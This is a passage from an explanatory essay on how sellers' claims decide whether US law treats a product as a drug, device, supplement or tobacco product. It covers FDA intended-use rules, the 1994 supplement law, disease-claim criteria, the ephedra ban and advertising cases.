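# Claims as regulatory boundaries: what supplements, wellness devices and crypto tokens suggest about AI sold as information

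## How a seller's claims decide which law applies

In several fields of law, the rules that govern a product depend on what its seller says it is for. A claim is any express or implied statement by a seller about what a product does or is for. Regulators and courts use claims and other evidence to work out the product's intended use, which is the purpose the law attributes to the seller. The same product can be a food in one shop and an unapproved drug in another just because the leaflets make different claims.

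American food and drug law, administered by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is the best-developed example of a seller's claims deciding which law applies. Its rules for drugs and devices show most clearly how far wording alone can move a product from one legal category to another. The comparable term in European law is a product's "intended purpose". US securities law covers a crypto token if its sale amounts to an investment contract, meaning that people put money into a common enterprise and expect profit from others' efforts. Companies that sell general-purpose AI (models or chatbots not built for one stated use) face the same kind of boundary when they offer answers about health, law or money as information and not as professional advice.

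### The definitions of drug and device

Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions; generally*, an article is a drug if it is "intended for use in the diagnosis, cure, mitigation, treatment, or prevention of disease". A separate clause covers anything other than food that is "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Components of drugs also count as drugs. So does anything listed in the official pharmacopoeias, which is the only category that does not depend on the word "intended".

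A medical device is an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended, like a drug, to treat disease or affect the body. Unlike a drug, it does not achieve its main purpose through chemical action in or on the body, or by being metabolized. Congress has also excluded certain software functions from the device definition. Neither the disease clause nor the body clause requires a minimum level of danger or potency.

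The body clause dates from 1938. Justice Stephen Breyer recounted its history in his dissent in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), reproduced by FindLaw. The 1906 Act had covered only listed medicines and substances for treating disease. The FDA drafted the new clause and told Congress that it wanted to cover products, especially slimming remedies, that nobody could describe as treatments for a disease. Tobacco companies later pointed out that the clause, read literally, might cover room air conditioners and thermal pajamas, and Breyer conceded that they might well be right to resist that reading.

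### One capsule, three sentences

Suppose a company fills identical capsules with glucosamine, a compound found in cartilage, and packs them in three bottles.

The first label reads "Glucosamine, 500 mg". The seller names the contents and makes no claim about disease or the body. The capsule is a dietary supplement, which US law treats as a food for most purposes, and the seller doesn't need FDA approval to sell it.

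The second reads "Helps keep joints flexible". This is a statement about how the body works, which lawyers call a structure/function claim. It would bring the capsule within the body clause if Congress had not made an exception for supplements. Under that exception, a truthful statement that follows the supplement rules does not make the product a drug under that clause "solely because" it appears on the label. According to the National Academies' *Appendix D*, the seller must be able to substantiate the statement and must make certain disclosures.

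The third label reads "Relieves arthritis". Arthritis is a disease, and the exception for structure/function claims exempts supplements only from the body clause, so the disease clause applies and the capsule is a drug. (A separate exception covers certain regulated claims that a food reduces the risk of a disease, but not promises of relief.) The capsule is almost certainly a "new drug" as well. A drug is new if qualified experts do not generally recognize it as safe and effective for the uses its labeling suggests, so this classification also depends on the label. A new drug must go through premarket review, a regulator's check of safety or effectiveness before a product may be sold. The company may not sell the third bottle until it has approval for arthritis, though it can go on selling the other two.

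### How the FDA proves intended use

The glucosamine example is easy because the contents are harmless and the labels are candid. For harder cases, the FDA relies on two nearly identical regulations, 21 CFR 201.128 for drugs and 21 CFR 801.4 for devices. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) defines intended use as "the objective intent of the persons legally responsible for the labeling". Because the test is objective, a seller's private or professed wishes do not settle the matter. In one prosecution, the trial judge told jurors to ask what a reasonable person would conclude the seller intended, given all the relevant information.

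Labels, advertisements and sales talk are the obvious evidence of a product's intended use. Under the regulations, its design or composition and the circumstances of its distribution also count, including people's use of it, with the seller's knowledge, for a purpose that isn't on the label. Intended use can change along the supply chain too. A distributor who sells a product for a new purpose must label it for that purpose, whatever the manufacturer intended.

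When the FDA last revised these rules, it set out decades of cases in the Federal Register (2021). Several concern sellers who mislabeled what their products were for. A shop in Duluth, Minnesota, sold synthetic marijuana as incense and bath salts, marked "not for human consumption", and a jury convicted the defendants of distributing misbranded drugs. Another seller offered the active ingredients of Viagra and Cialis online as "for research only", and a jury convicted him on all 23 counts. In an older case about imitation cocaine labeled as incense, the court wrote that "self-serving labels cannot be allowed to mask the vendor's true intent".

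People who sold balloons of nitrous oxide in the car park of a rock concert made no claims about them, but this did not help their defence. The judge thought the lack of any label might even strengthen the government's case, since buyers could learn all they needed to know from the setting. In a case about surgeons' gloves, the maker denied that it meant them for medical procedures. The court considered that the maker's only customer, the US government, bought gloves only for medical use, and that the cornstarch in the maker's store was a type used only with surgical gloves.

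Design can count in the same way. The FDA's examples include a stent sized for a use other than the one on its label, and a product name such as "CardioCalm", which implies an effect on the heart. Some commenters worried that design evidence would discourage manufacturers from building products with several possible uses. The agency replied that its practice was long-standing and had not had that effect. It gave the example of software with a locked medical function. The FDA may not review the function while it stays locked, but the firm must obtain any necessary clearance before unlocking it.

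A seller's claims can make a harmless product a drug under the law, as happened in 1963 to honey promoted as a panacea. But the seller of a potent substance can't reliably avoid drug regulation by leaving such claims out.

The agency's long list of citations makes the extent of the asymmetry look more settled than it is. Industry commenters argued that only promotional claims should count, and some cases had relied on nothing else. The FDA answered that very few courts, if any, had excluded other evidence because it was not promotional, which seems right. But most of its vivid examples involve street drugs or hidden pharmaceuticals, where the innocent explanation was barely credible. A jury would have much less to infer from if the product had many real, ordinary uses.

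### What a firm may know about unapproved uses

The most troublesome issue in drafting the current rule was how to treat a manufacturer's knowledge of unapproved uses. The FDA approves a drug or device for specific uses, and any other use is "off-label" (Gonzalez and Agostinelli, 2022, *The FDA's "Intended Use" Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions to Meet Market*). Doctors may prescribe off-label when they judge it suits the patient, and manufacturers often know they do. Under the older regulation, a manufacturer who knew of such a use had to supply adequate labeling for it. The FDA proposed dropping that requirement in 2015. In January 2017 it issued a version of the rule that referred to the "totality of the evidence", then suspended it after industry groups petitioned against what they called a new and unsupported standard.

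The final rule of August 2021 deleted the old sentence and added a limit. The FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use of an approved drug "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are prescribing or using the drug that way. The same limit applies to devices that the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized, and to devices exempt from premarket notification.

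Each part of that wording narrows the protection:

- The product must already be lawfully on the market as a medical product for at least one use. A footnote in the Federal Register confirms that the agency's position does not extend to other products, and the FDA's own definitions place supplements, ordinary foods and cosmetics among the products "unapproved for any medical use".
- The users in question must be health care providers, meaning people whom a state licenses or authorizes to prescribe or use medical products professionally. Consumers who treat themselves are not in the text.
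- Knowledge must be the only evidence. Commenters asked the FDA to delete "solely", and it refused, so knowledge can still count alongside other facts.

The 2021 limit therefore does not protect a firm that has never obtained clearance for any medical use. Such a firm's knowledge of how customers use its product is still not necessarily enough to make the product a drug or device. Under the rule, that knowledge remains one circumstance from which a court may infer intent.

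### Nicotine as a test

The Supreme Court declined to decide whether a product can be a drug or device without any claims from its seller. In 1996 the FDA asserted authority over cigarettes as companies ordinarily sold them, with no promise of therapeutic benefit. It reasoned that nicotine's effects on mood, weight and craving were so well known that manufacturers must have intended them, that people smoked almost entirely for those effects, and that the companies had designed cigarettes to deliver the doses needed to produce them. Internal documents supported the last point. In 1972 an industry scientist had urged executives to think of the cigarette as "a dispenser for a dose unit of nicotine".

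The companies answered that "intended" was a term of art that referred only to a seller's claims. Five justices found it unnecessary to decide whether that was right. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote for them that if cigarettes were devices, the FDA would have to take them off the market as unsafe, but Congress had passed six tobacco statutes since 1965 on the assumption that they would stay on sale. Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, rejected the companies' argument, noting that the Act "does not use the word 'claimed'; it uses the word 'intended'" (opinion on FindLaw).

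Congress filled the gap in 2009 with the Tobacco Act, which gave the FDA separate powers over tobacco products. In April 2009, the FDA refused entry to a shipment of electronic cigarettes because they appeared to be unapproved drug-device combinations. The importer, NJOY, marketed them for "smoking pleasure". NJOY won in the D.C. Circuit in *Sottera, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2010). The court held that the FDA could regulate products derived from tobacco as drugs or devices only if the seller marketed them for therapeutic purposes, and otherwise had to use the Tobacco Act. The same e-cigarette would thus be a tobacco product if sold for pleasure and a drug if sold as a way to stop smoking. The FDA had already approved nicotine gums and patches as drugs.

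This test depends on a seller's claims about as fully as any in American law, but it doesn't extend easily to other products. The D.C. Circuit based it on the history of tobacco legislation, limited the decision to tobacco products and declined to say how far the body clause reaches for anything else. The ruling also upheld only a preliminary injunction, on a limited record, and left the FDA free to show later that NJOY did make therapeutic claims. Judge Merrick Garland agreed with the result but relied on the wording of the 2009 Tobacco Act, because he did not think *Brown & Williamson* covered products that contain no tobacco. It also mattered that the FDA kept other powers. In weighing the public interest, the judges noted that the agency could use the Tobacco Act to reduce any harm from e-cigarettes. A court would not have that reassurance if a seller's wording took a product out of one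 regime without placing it in another.

### Why legislators use claims, and why sellers can work with them

Claims are easy to check. An inspector can read a label in a minute, while the glove case required evidence about customers and cornstarch. Regulating products by their purpose also excludes ordinary goods. The FDA does not regulate industrial silicone until someone offers to inject it into a person's body, as one clinic operator did. Laws outside medicine also depend on purpose. In examples that the FDA borrowed from the legal scholar Christopher Robertson, a glass pipe is drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for drugs, and aviation rules apply to a vehicle only if someone intends it to fly.

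Legislators can also say that a boundary based on claims respects speech, because the seller may still make an accurate medical claim after proving it in premarket review. Companies have never fully accepted this, and several told the FDA that using truthful statements as evidence against them punishes the statements. In 2015 a federal district court in New York agreed with a version of that argument. Most appeals courts to consider the question have sided with the FDA, reasoning that the government may use a person's words to prove intent without making the words the offense.

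Premarket review requires a seller to pay for research into safety and effectiveness before the first lawful sale, and again for each new use, while rewording a label costs almost nothing. Congress accepted the expense of review because penalties after sale come too late for the people a product has already harmed. In one case that the FDA cites, a man sold the active ingredient of a cough suppressant for recreational use, and five customers died in the four months his company operated.

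Much rewording is honest. The company selling the glucosamine capsules may have no evidence about arthritis and be right not to mention it. Rewording becomes evasion when the seller expects buyers to infer the claim it left out. Honest and evasive sellers can both use a disclaimer, a statement that a product is not for a given use or has not been officially evaluated, so courts weigh it against everything else they know about the sale.

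Even a product that meets the legal definition may never face the full rules. Under enforcement discretion, an agency announces that it will not apply a law to certain products it could regulate. The FDA relies partly on this discretion in its treatment of low-risk wellness products such as fitness bands. It takes a similar approach to speech, publishing guidance on communications it does not intend to object to. One commenter asked the FDA to turn those policies into binding regulations, since guidance does not bind the Justice Department, which prosecutes these cases. The FDA declined, saying the request went beyond the scope of the rule.

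## Dietary supplements and the line between body function and disease

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 created the exception that allows a supplement maker to promise flexible joints but not relief from arthritis. By then, the FDA had spent decades looking for a legal category that would let it control supplements before they went on sale, but Congress and the courts kept blocking the ones it tried.

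### How the 1994 Act came about

The FDA first regulated supplements by their claims, treating them as drugs when their labels or leaflets promised health benefits. The Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that literature sent separately from a product could count as labeling if it belonged to the same distribution program. In 1973 the FDA tried regulating by potency, issuing rules that made most vitamins and minerals drugs if they exceeded 150% of the recommended daily allowance (Hegefeld, 2000, *Overview of Federal Regulation of Dietary Supplements*). Congress took that power away three years later.

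Next the FDA argued that the ingredient inside a capsule was a food additive. An additive needs approval unless experts generally recognize it as safe, so this theory would have put the burden of proving safety on industry. Two federal appeals courts rejected it in 1993 for supplements with a single ingredient. In a case about black currant oil, the Seventh Circuit called the theory an "Alice-in-Wonderland approach" that would make every component of a food an additive.

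The FDA had reasons to persist. In 1989 L-tryptophan, an amino acid that people took for their health, caused at least 1,500 cases of a rare illness, and 38 people died. The following year Congress passed a law on health claims, which link a nutrient in a food to a disease. The law let the FDA choose the standard of evidence for supplements. The FDA proposed the standard for ordinary foods, "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts, and rejected nearly all of the ten claims Congress had told it to evaluate. It also considered a structure/function claim on anything but a recognized vitamin or mineral to be an unapproved drug claim.

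Senator Orrin Hatch complained that the FDA had decided to "put herbs in the same regulatory category as tetracycline", an antibiotic. His first bill failed in 1992, though Congress agreed to a one-year moratorium on the new rules. In April 1993 he introduced another, which would have excluded supplements from the definition of a drug and allowed health claims that accurately reflected the current evidence. David Kessler, the FDA commissioner, told Congress that companies were already selling hundreds of supplements as treatments for serious illnesses such as cancer. He denied that the agency planned to clear the shelves. Retailers held a "National Blackout Day", draping products in black to show customers what they might lose.

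The 1994 compromise let sellers make structure/function claims without premarket review, while health claims and promises of treatment would still need the FDA's authorization or approval. The FDA gained the power to act against a supplement that posed an imminent threat to public health, and manufacturers accepted a general duty to follow good manufacturing practice. Congress passed the bill without dissent, and President Clinton signed it on October 25. In his signing statement, he criticized regulators who had "paradoxically limited the information to make healthful choices".

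### What the seller must do

A label may describe how an ingredient affects the body ("calcium builds strong bones") or maintains normal function ("fiber maintains bowel regularity"). According to the FDA's *Structure/Function Claims*, a label may also describe general well-being. It may describe a benefit for a deficiency disease such as scurvy if it also states how widespread the disease is in the United States.

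Before using any of these statements, the maker must have evidence that the statement is truthful and not misleading. The maker keeps this evidence and does not have to send it to the FDA, which admitted in 2000 that it lacked the resources to check the quality of such evidence in most cases.

The maker must also notify the FDA of the claim, but has until 30 days after first marketing the product with it. Customers may therefore be taking the capsules before the agency receives the notice. If the FDA does not object, that does not mean it accepts the claim. By 1998 the agency had received about 2,300 notices, and it estimated that about 22,500 labels carried structure/function claims.

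Finally, the label must carry a prominent disclaimer in bold type: "This statement has not been evaluated by the Food and Drug Administration ..." The maker prints the disclaimer next to the claim or links the two with a symbol such as an asterisk.

FDA regulations also require the disclaimer on every panel of the label that has such a claim. In its *Letter to the Dietary Supplement Industry on the DSHEA Disclaimer* (2025), the FDA announced enforcement discretion for this requirement, which it had "rarely, if ever" enforced, and said it would probably propose to drop it. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, has asked for a quick rule confirming that one boxed disclaimer is enough (*CRN Files Citizen Petition Urging FDA to Clarify DSHEA Disclaimer Placement*, 2026).

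In July 2026 the American College of Physicians proposed premarket approval for supplements, similar to that for drugs. Leading trade associations rejected the idea (Stern, 2026, *‘Not prescription drugs’*).

### The ten criteria

Diseases are abnormalities in the body's structure or function, so a seller could describe almost any treatment by its effect on the body without naming the disease. The FDA acknowledged this when it proposed a test for disease claims in April 1998. It received more than 235,000 submissions, many of them form letters, and published the final rule on January 6, 2000 (65 FR 1000).

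Under the FDA's *Regulations on Statements Made for Dietary Supplements* (2000), a statement is a disease claim if it meets any one of ten criteria, whether expressly or by implication. The FDA gave examples for nine of them, some in the 1998 proposal and some in the final rule:

| The seller claims or implies that the product... | Allowed | Disease claim |
|---|---|---|
| affects a specific disease or class of diseases | "helps maintain cardiovascular function" | "protective against the development of cancer" |
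| affects the characteristic signs or symptoms of a disease | "helps support cartilage and joint function" | "reduces joint pain" |
| affects an abnormal condition linked to a natural state, if the condition is uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm | mild memory problems associated with aging | senile dementia |
| affects disease, through its name, formulation, citations, pictures or the word "disease" | "HeartTabs", on a label about healthy circulation | "CircuCure" |
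| belongs to a class of products intended for disease | "tonic" | "antidepressant" |
| is a substitute for a treatment for disease | "use as part of your weight loss plan" | "Herbal Prozac" |
| adds to the effect of a drug or treatment for disease | "help maintain a healthy blood sugar level" | the same phrase with "when taking insulin" added |
| has a role in the body's response to disease | "supports the immune system" | "supports the body's antiviral capabilities" |
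| treats the side effects of a treatment, if those side effects are diseases | "helps maintain intestinal flora" | "helps individuals using antibiotics to maintain normal intestinal flora" |

The tenth criterion covers anything else that suggests an effect on disease. Manufacturers objected that the FDA could use it against any claim. The agency replied that it would still have to show that the statement implied such an effect.

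The criterion on names and pictures is the most detailed. A product's name may not include a word such as "cure" or "prevent", or a recognizable part of a disease's name. "CarpalHealth" fails because it refers to carpal tunnel syndrome. The FDA's *Small Entity Compliance Guide on Structure/Function Claims* (2002) allows pictures of healthy organs but ordinarily not the heart symbol, which people associate with preventing heart disease. Even a healthy electrocardiogram tracing is a disease claim, because the average buyer can't tell it from an unhealthy one. A scientific article with a disease in its title may appear in a bibliography if it supports the permitted claim, but not on the package itself.

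Many manufacturers thought that only express claims should count as disease claims. They argued that Congress had foreseen the overlap between disease and body function and dealt with it by requiring the disclaimer. The FDA answered that if Congress had considered the disclaimer sufficient, it would not have prohibited disease claims as well. The agency also saw no sense in forbidding "treats angina" but allowing "relieves crushing chest pain", since buyers would understand both as disease claims. Drug companies would also have less reason to pay for trials if a supplement maker could imply the same benefit without any.

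This is a convincing reading of the Act, but it leaves the agency to judge what each phrase implies.

### Why the FDA narrowed its definition of disease

The 1998 proposal defined disease as any departure from, or disruption of, a body part's "normal structure or function" that produced a characteristic set of signs or symptoms. It would have replaced the FDA's 1993 definition, written for health claims on food. The older definition required "damage" to an organ or system that kept it from working properly, or a state of health that led to such a failure, like high blood pressure. The FDA worried that the word "damage" might exclude most mental illnesses, which leave no visible injury.

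Medical groups mostly supported the broader definition of disease. Almost all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it, and one commenter predicted that wrinkles and gray hair would be classified as diseases. In the final rule, the FDA returned to the narrower 1993 definition. It said this suited Congress's aim of letting supplements carry more claims without being regulated as drugs.

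The FDA limited its concession by saying it would treat an organ's failure to work properly as indirect evidence of damage, which kept psychiatric illnesses and migraine within the definition of disease. It also reserved the right to propose a broader definition if public health required one.

Another change made the rule easier to apply. Under the proposal, a claim about a symptom counted as a disease claim if consumers or health professionals would recognize the symptom as characteristic of a disease. Manufacturers asked whether they would have to run surveys, and one commenter pointed out that a claim would become illegal as soon as buyers understood it. The final criterion is whether the symptom is in fact characteristic of the disease, which a company can look up in a medical textbook.

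### Working through the phrases

Cholesterol was the hardest case under the symptom criterion. The FDA had proposed to allow "helps maintain a healthy cholesterol level" and to treat "lowers cholesterol" as a disease claim. A trade association asked, "What is a healthy cholesterol level, but a lower cholesterol level?" The FDA replied that a normal level is not a sign of disease, and that the body needs cholesterol for cell membranes, nerve sheaths, hormones and bile. But it changed the approved wording to "helps to maintain cholesterol levels that are already within the normal range", partly because people had begun to use "healthy cholesterol" for one type of cholesterol.

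"Lowers cholesterol" remained a disease claim no matter how the seller qualified it. The FDA feared that people with high cholesterol would take a supplement instead of drugs that trials had shown to reduce deaths.

Cholesterol is a component of nerve sheaths, but few people who buy a cholesterol capsule are likely to have that in mind. Two commenters observed that changing the phrase did not change what the product did or how people used it. That is true, but it is an objection to the Act, since Congress had chosen to regulate the statement.

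A claim that a supplement "maintains" health can still imply a disease because of the people the seller names. The FDA allows "maintains healthy lung function" but not "maintains healthy lungs in smokers", which implies that the product prevents lung disease. It also rejected "helps to maintain normal urine flow in men over 50 years old". Flow usually diminishes at that age, in most cases because of an enlarged prostate, so a product that maintained it would really be improving it.

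Adding "occasional" often turns a disease claim into a structure/function claim. A claim to relieve occasional constipation, heartburn or sleeplessness is a structure/function claim because these complaints have many causes besides disease. Chronic constipation, recurrent heartburn and insomnia are medical conditions, so claims to relieve them are disease claims.

The FDA's treatment of immune system claims depends on how specific they are. It permitted "supports the immune system", reasoning that the phrase need not refer to disease because white blood cells do other work besides fighting infection, such as disposing of old red blood cells. It treated claims about antiviral capabilities as disease claims because those capabilities serve only to fight viruses. A consumer organization thought both phrases were disease claims, while other commenters considered the permitted one too vague to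 be useful.

The agency was not always consistent. In 1998 it listed "inhibits platelet aggregation" as an acceptable claim. In 2000 it reversed itself, because doctors use drugs that work this way to prevent strokes and heart attacks. Yet in the same 2000 document it found no disease claim in a commenter's proposed statement that ginger supports the cardiovascular system by inhibiting the synthesis of substances "associated with platelet aggregation".

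Permitted phrases can also be harder to test than forbidden ones. One commenter argued that no adequate study could show that cranberry extract "supports healthy urinary tract functioning", whereas a company could test whether it reduced infections in susceptible people. The FDA did not accept that such claims were impossible to substantiate. It agreed that some would be difficult, but said that this did not change the terms of the Act. Even a company with good evidence that its product reduced infections could not lawfully say so without FDA authorization or approval. Without that review, it would have to make a vaguer claim than its evidence supported.

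### Aging and the menstrual cycle

The FDA retreated most visibly on conditions that accompany a normal stage of life. It had proposed classifying hot flashes, premenstrual syndrome and age-related loss of sexual function as diseases, but most commenters on the subject objected that these were too common to be abnormal.

Under the final rule, a condition linked to a natural state counts as a disease only if it is uncommon or can cause significant or permanent harm. The FDA would ordinarily call a condition common if more than half of the people in that state have it. Sellers may therefore offer products for wrinkles, hair loss, hot flashes, morning sickness and ordinary acne without prior review, but not for osteoporosis, glaucoma or cystic acne. The rule also allows claims about cramps and mild mood changes during the menstrual cycle, but not about severe depression.

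The FDA acknowledged that the medical status of the milder conditions was "a matter of debate" and relied on its reading of what Congress intended. It did not accept that a condition is normal just because it is common. Some commenters wanted to treat an enlarged prostate as normal because so many older men have one. The FDA replied that aging does not cause the condition, and that the condition can do lasting harm without effective treatment.

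This criterion works well enough when buyers know how serious their condition is, but less well for memory. A person with early dementia could easily think "mild memory problems associated with aging" describes their own case, and the label would give them no reason to see a doctor.

### Red yeast rice

Careful wording was not enough to keep Cholestin on sale. Pharmanex made it from red yeast rice and sold it to promote healthy cholesterol levels, a claim close to the one the FDA later approved. The 10th Circuit Court of Appeals (2000) explained that the rice contained mevinolin, which is chemically identical to lovastatin, the active ingredient of the prescription drug Mevacor. The FDA had approved Mevacor in 1987.

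The 1994 Act excludes some drug ingredients from its definition of a dietary supplement. Companies may not sell a substance as a supplement if the FDA approved it as a drug before anyone had marketed it as a food or supplement. They also may not sell it if researchers had begun substantial clinical trials of it as a drug, and made them public, before it was marketed that way. The exclusion therefore depends on the order of events, regardless of what the seller claims.

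On May 20, 1998, the FDA (1998) decided that lovastatin fell within the exclusion and that Cholestin was not a supplement. Red yeast rice was a traditional food, but the agency found that the traditional product differed from Cholestin. In a passage quoted on the FDA Law Blog, it said that the traditional product was fermented at temperatures that did not allow significant levels of lovastatin to form.

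Pharmanex sued, and in February 1999 a federal district judge ruled for the company in *Pharmanex, Inc. v. Shalala* (Kimball, 1999), holding that the exclusion covered only finished drugs, such as Mevacor tablets. The appeals court reversed in July 2000. It found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the FDA's view that the exclusion also covered active ingredients.

Two factual questions went back to Judge Dale Kimball. Pharmanex argued that its manufacturing and marketing did not emphasize lovastatin (Natural Products Insider, 2001). In spring 2001, Kimball upheld the FDA's findings that the company was in effect making and selling lovastatin, and that nobody had marketed lovastatin as a food or supplement before 1987. Pharmanex then suspended US sales of Cholestin, according to Natural Products Insider's *Pharmanex Suspends U.S. Sales of Cholestin After Court Decision*.

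The exclusion protects the incentive to test drugs. During the debate over the 2000 rule, one commenter feared that a company could take the active ingredient of an expensively tested medicine, claim only that it maintains good health, and charge less for it. The FDA responded by pointing to the exclusion. But a company that markets a substance as a supplement before drug research begins can keep selling it after another company wins approval for it as a drug.

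The FDA can also lift the exclusion for a particular ingredient by regulation. It proposed this for the first time on November 16, 2026, for N-acetylcysteine (NAC), whose status had been uncertain for years (Stern, 2026, *FDA proposes NAC supplement rule amid drug preclusion debate*).

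## How supplement claims were policed and whether the disclaimer works

Companies can sell a supplement before the FDA knows it exists, so the agency does most of its policing afterwards. Its hardest case under the 1994 Act was ephedra, a plant extract that companies sold for weight loss, energy and athletic performance.

### Ephedra

Ephedra contains ephedrine and related stimulants, which raise blood pressure and speed up the heart, much as adrenaline does. During the 1990s the FDA received reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths among people who had taken it. Expert advisers met in 1995 and 1996, and in June 1997 the agency proposed restrictions short of a ban. It wanted each serving to contain less than 8 milligrams of the stimulants and labels to limit use to seven days. It also proposed prohibiting claims such as weight loss, which encouraged people to keep taking the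 product, according to the FDA's *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004).

The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the proposal in 1999. It agreed that ephedra could cause serious health problems, but criticized the FDA for using individual reports of harm to set limits on dose and duration. A report that someone had a stroke after taking a capsule doesn't show that the capsule caused it, and provides little evidence about what dose would have been safe. The FDA withdrew the proposed limits in April 2000. Trade associations then asked the agency to drop the rest of the proposal in favor of a labeling standard written by the industry, while the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a ban.

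Stronger evidence came in 2003, when the research organization RAND reviewed ephedra for the National Institutes of Health. RAND found limited evidence of short-term weight loss and no clinical trials of ephedra supplements for athletic performance. It also identified 21 "sentinel events", including strokes, heart attacks and deaths, for which investigators had excluded other explanations with reasonable certainty.

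That July, the General Accounting Office testified about customers' calls to Metabolife, which made an ephedra product. It found 14,684 call records with at least one reported adverse event, including 92 serious events. Most of the people with serious events had stayed within the label's directions, where the records had enough detail to tell. The 1994 Act had not required the company to pass such reports to the FDA. In 2006, Congress required companies to report serious adverse events.

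On February 11, 2004, the FDA published a ban on ephedra supplements at every dose, and it took effect on April 12. The agency rejected warning labels as a substitute because it thought long-term use generally needed a doctor's supervision.

Manufacturers could still sell ephedrine tablets without a prescription for mild asthma, because the tablets were regulated as drugs. The FDA said it might accept an ephedra supplement for brief, occasional use if the benefit outweighed the risk. But its experience with the drugs suggested that only disease uses would show such a benefit, and supplement makers may not claim those uses. Ephedra sellers had therefore given up the claims most likely to justify the risk when they stayed outside drug law.

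### Who had to prove what

Under the 1994 Act, a supplement is "adulterated", and so illegal to sell, if it presents "a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when used as the label suggests or, if the label gives no directions, under ordinary use. The government must prove the risk with scientific evidence, though it need not show that the product injured particular people. Manufacturers had no duty to supply any of that evidence. The FDA commissioned its own research, and its file on ephedra grew to more than 130,000 pages.

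Nutraceutical, which had sold ephedra since 1988, challenged the ban in federal court in Utah. In 2005 a district judge ruled that the FDA had gone against Congress's intent by requiring proof that ephedra had a benefit. The judge also found that the agency had not proved an unreasonable risk at 10 milligrams a day or less, and barred it from enforcing the ban against Nutraceutical at those doses.

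The Tenth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2006. In *Nutraceutical Corporation v. von Eschenbach*, Eagan (2006) reasoned for the court that "unreasonable" had to mean something different from "significant". A risk is unreasonable if the benefits do not justify it, so the FDA had to consider both. The agency had gathered the data and weighed them at its own expense, so the burden of proof had stayed with the government. The judges also deferred to the FDA because the company was challenging a rule. If the agency had sued a manufacturer instead, a court would have decided the matter afresh.

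The Supreme Court refused to hear Nutraceutical's appeal on May 14, 2007, according to Nutraceuticals World's *Battle Against Risk Benefits Continues* (2007). This was almost ten years after the FDA first proposed limits on ephedra, and companies had sold it for nearly seven of those years.

The burden of proof did not cause all of that delay. The FDA's evidence in 1997 was thin, and the auditors were right to question the dose limits. But under premarket review, ephedra would have stayed off the market until its sellers filled the same gap in the evidence.

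### Warning letters and advertising cases

When the FDA finds a disease claim on a supplement, it can send the company a warning letter, seize the goods or go to court, and it usually needs no evidence beyond the wording of the label.

A structure/function claim with poor support is harder to challenge. The FDA must prove that the claim is false or misleading, and it cannot force the maker to hand over its evidence, according to *Dietary Supplements* (2012), an audit by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General.

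The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices advertising, has an easier task. It requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it, so a company can break the law just by making a claim without evidence. The FTC can also demand the company's files during an investigation.

The FTC's best-known case in this field concerned POM Wonderful, which sold pomegranate juice and supplements. POM had spent more than $35 million on research, and it cited some of the results in advertisements about heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. In 2013 the FTC found 36 advertisements and promotional items false or misleading. It ordered the company to support any future disease claim with at least two randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to the product or a comparison. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit upheld the findings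 of deception but reduced the requirement to one trial, holding that the FTC had not justified requiring two in every case.

The FTC drew on this and other cases in its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, published in December 2022. The guidance replaced a 1998 guide for supplement advertisers and extended the advice to other health products, including apps. The FTC generally expects randomized controlled trials to support health claims. The guidance also warns that the supplement disclaimer will not correct an otherwise deceptive advertisement.

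### Pearson v. Shalala

While the FTC asked for better evidence, the courts limited the FDA's power to forbid claims that lacked it. Durk Pearson and Sandy Shaw, who sold supplement formulas, wanted to use four health claims, including one that linked antioxidant vitamins to a lower risk of some cancers. The FDA refused to allow them because it found no "significant scientific agreement" behind them.

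In *Pearson v. Shalala* (1999), the D.C. Circuit held that this refusal violated the First Amendment. The government had argued that health claims without significant scientific agreement were inherently misleading because consumers could not judge them at the point of sale. The court called that argument "almost frivolous" and treated the claims as only potentially misleading. It said the FDA had to consider, before banning them, whether a disclaimer about the state of the evidence could correct any false impression. The agency could still ban a claim if the evidence against it clearly outweighed the evidence for it, and it could still try to show that a particular disclaimer would confuse people.

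The FDA now permits "qualified health claims", which have some credible evidence but not enough to meet the usual standard. The seller must add wording that explains how the evidence is limited. That wording is more informative than the disclaimer on structure/function claims, which doesn't indicate whether the evidence is good or bad.

*Pearson* put the burden on the government to show that a disclaimer would fail. That is a reasonable way to protect speech, but much then depends on whether shoppers read and understand the small print.

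### What the Inspector General found

In its 2012 audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General examined 127 supplements for weight loss or immune support, about half from shops in five cities and half from websites. Twenty percent carried prohibited disease claims. One label included the phrase "a cure for every ailment". Nine products, or 7%, had no disclaimer.

The auditors also asked manufacturers for the evidence behind their structure/function claims. They received 1,624 documents, covering 72 of the 119 products they had asked about. About a third of the documents were human studies, and only 2% of those studies had tested the actual product. One company cited a study of people drinking brewed tea to support its claim that its green tea extract burned fat, and another sent a 30-year-old handwritten college term paper.

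A third of the human studies were about diseases, which the labels could not legally mention. The auditors said this raised questions about what the permitted claims implied.

FDA staff could find the required notification letters for only 21 of the 127 products, and in 11 of those letters the claims did not match the label. The Inspector General recommended that the FDA seek legal authority to demand companies' evidence for their claims, and the agency said it would consider doing so.

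None of the 557 human studies in the audit met all four of the FDA's recommendations for good evidence, but no single study could, because one of the four is that a company should consider the whole body of evidence. The recommendations were also not binding, and the auditors did not judge whether any claim was true.

They also did not draw a random sample, since nobody had a complete list of supplements to draw from. They chose two fast-growing categories, so the percentages do not apply to the whole market. A trade association representative told Nutraceuticals World (*Structure/Function Claims Fail to Meet Federal Requirements*, 2012) that 127 products out of an estimated 29,000 "shouldn't smear the entire industry". On the other hand, companies answered the request for evidence voluntarily, and those without any had little reason to reply.

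### Injuries, and the case for light regulation

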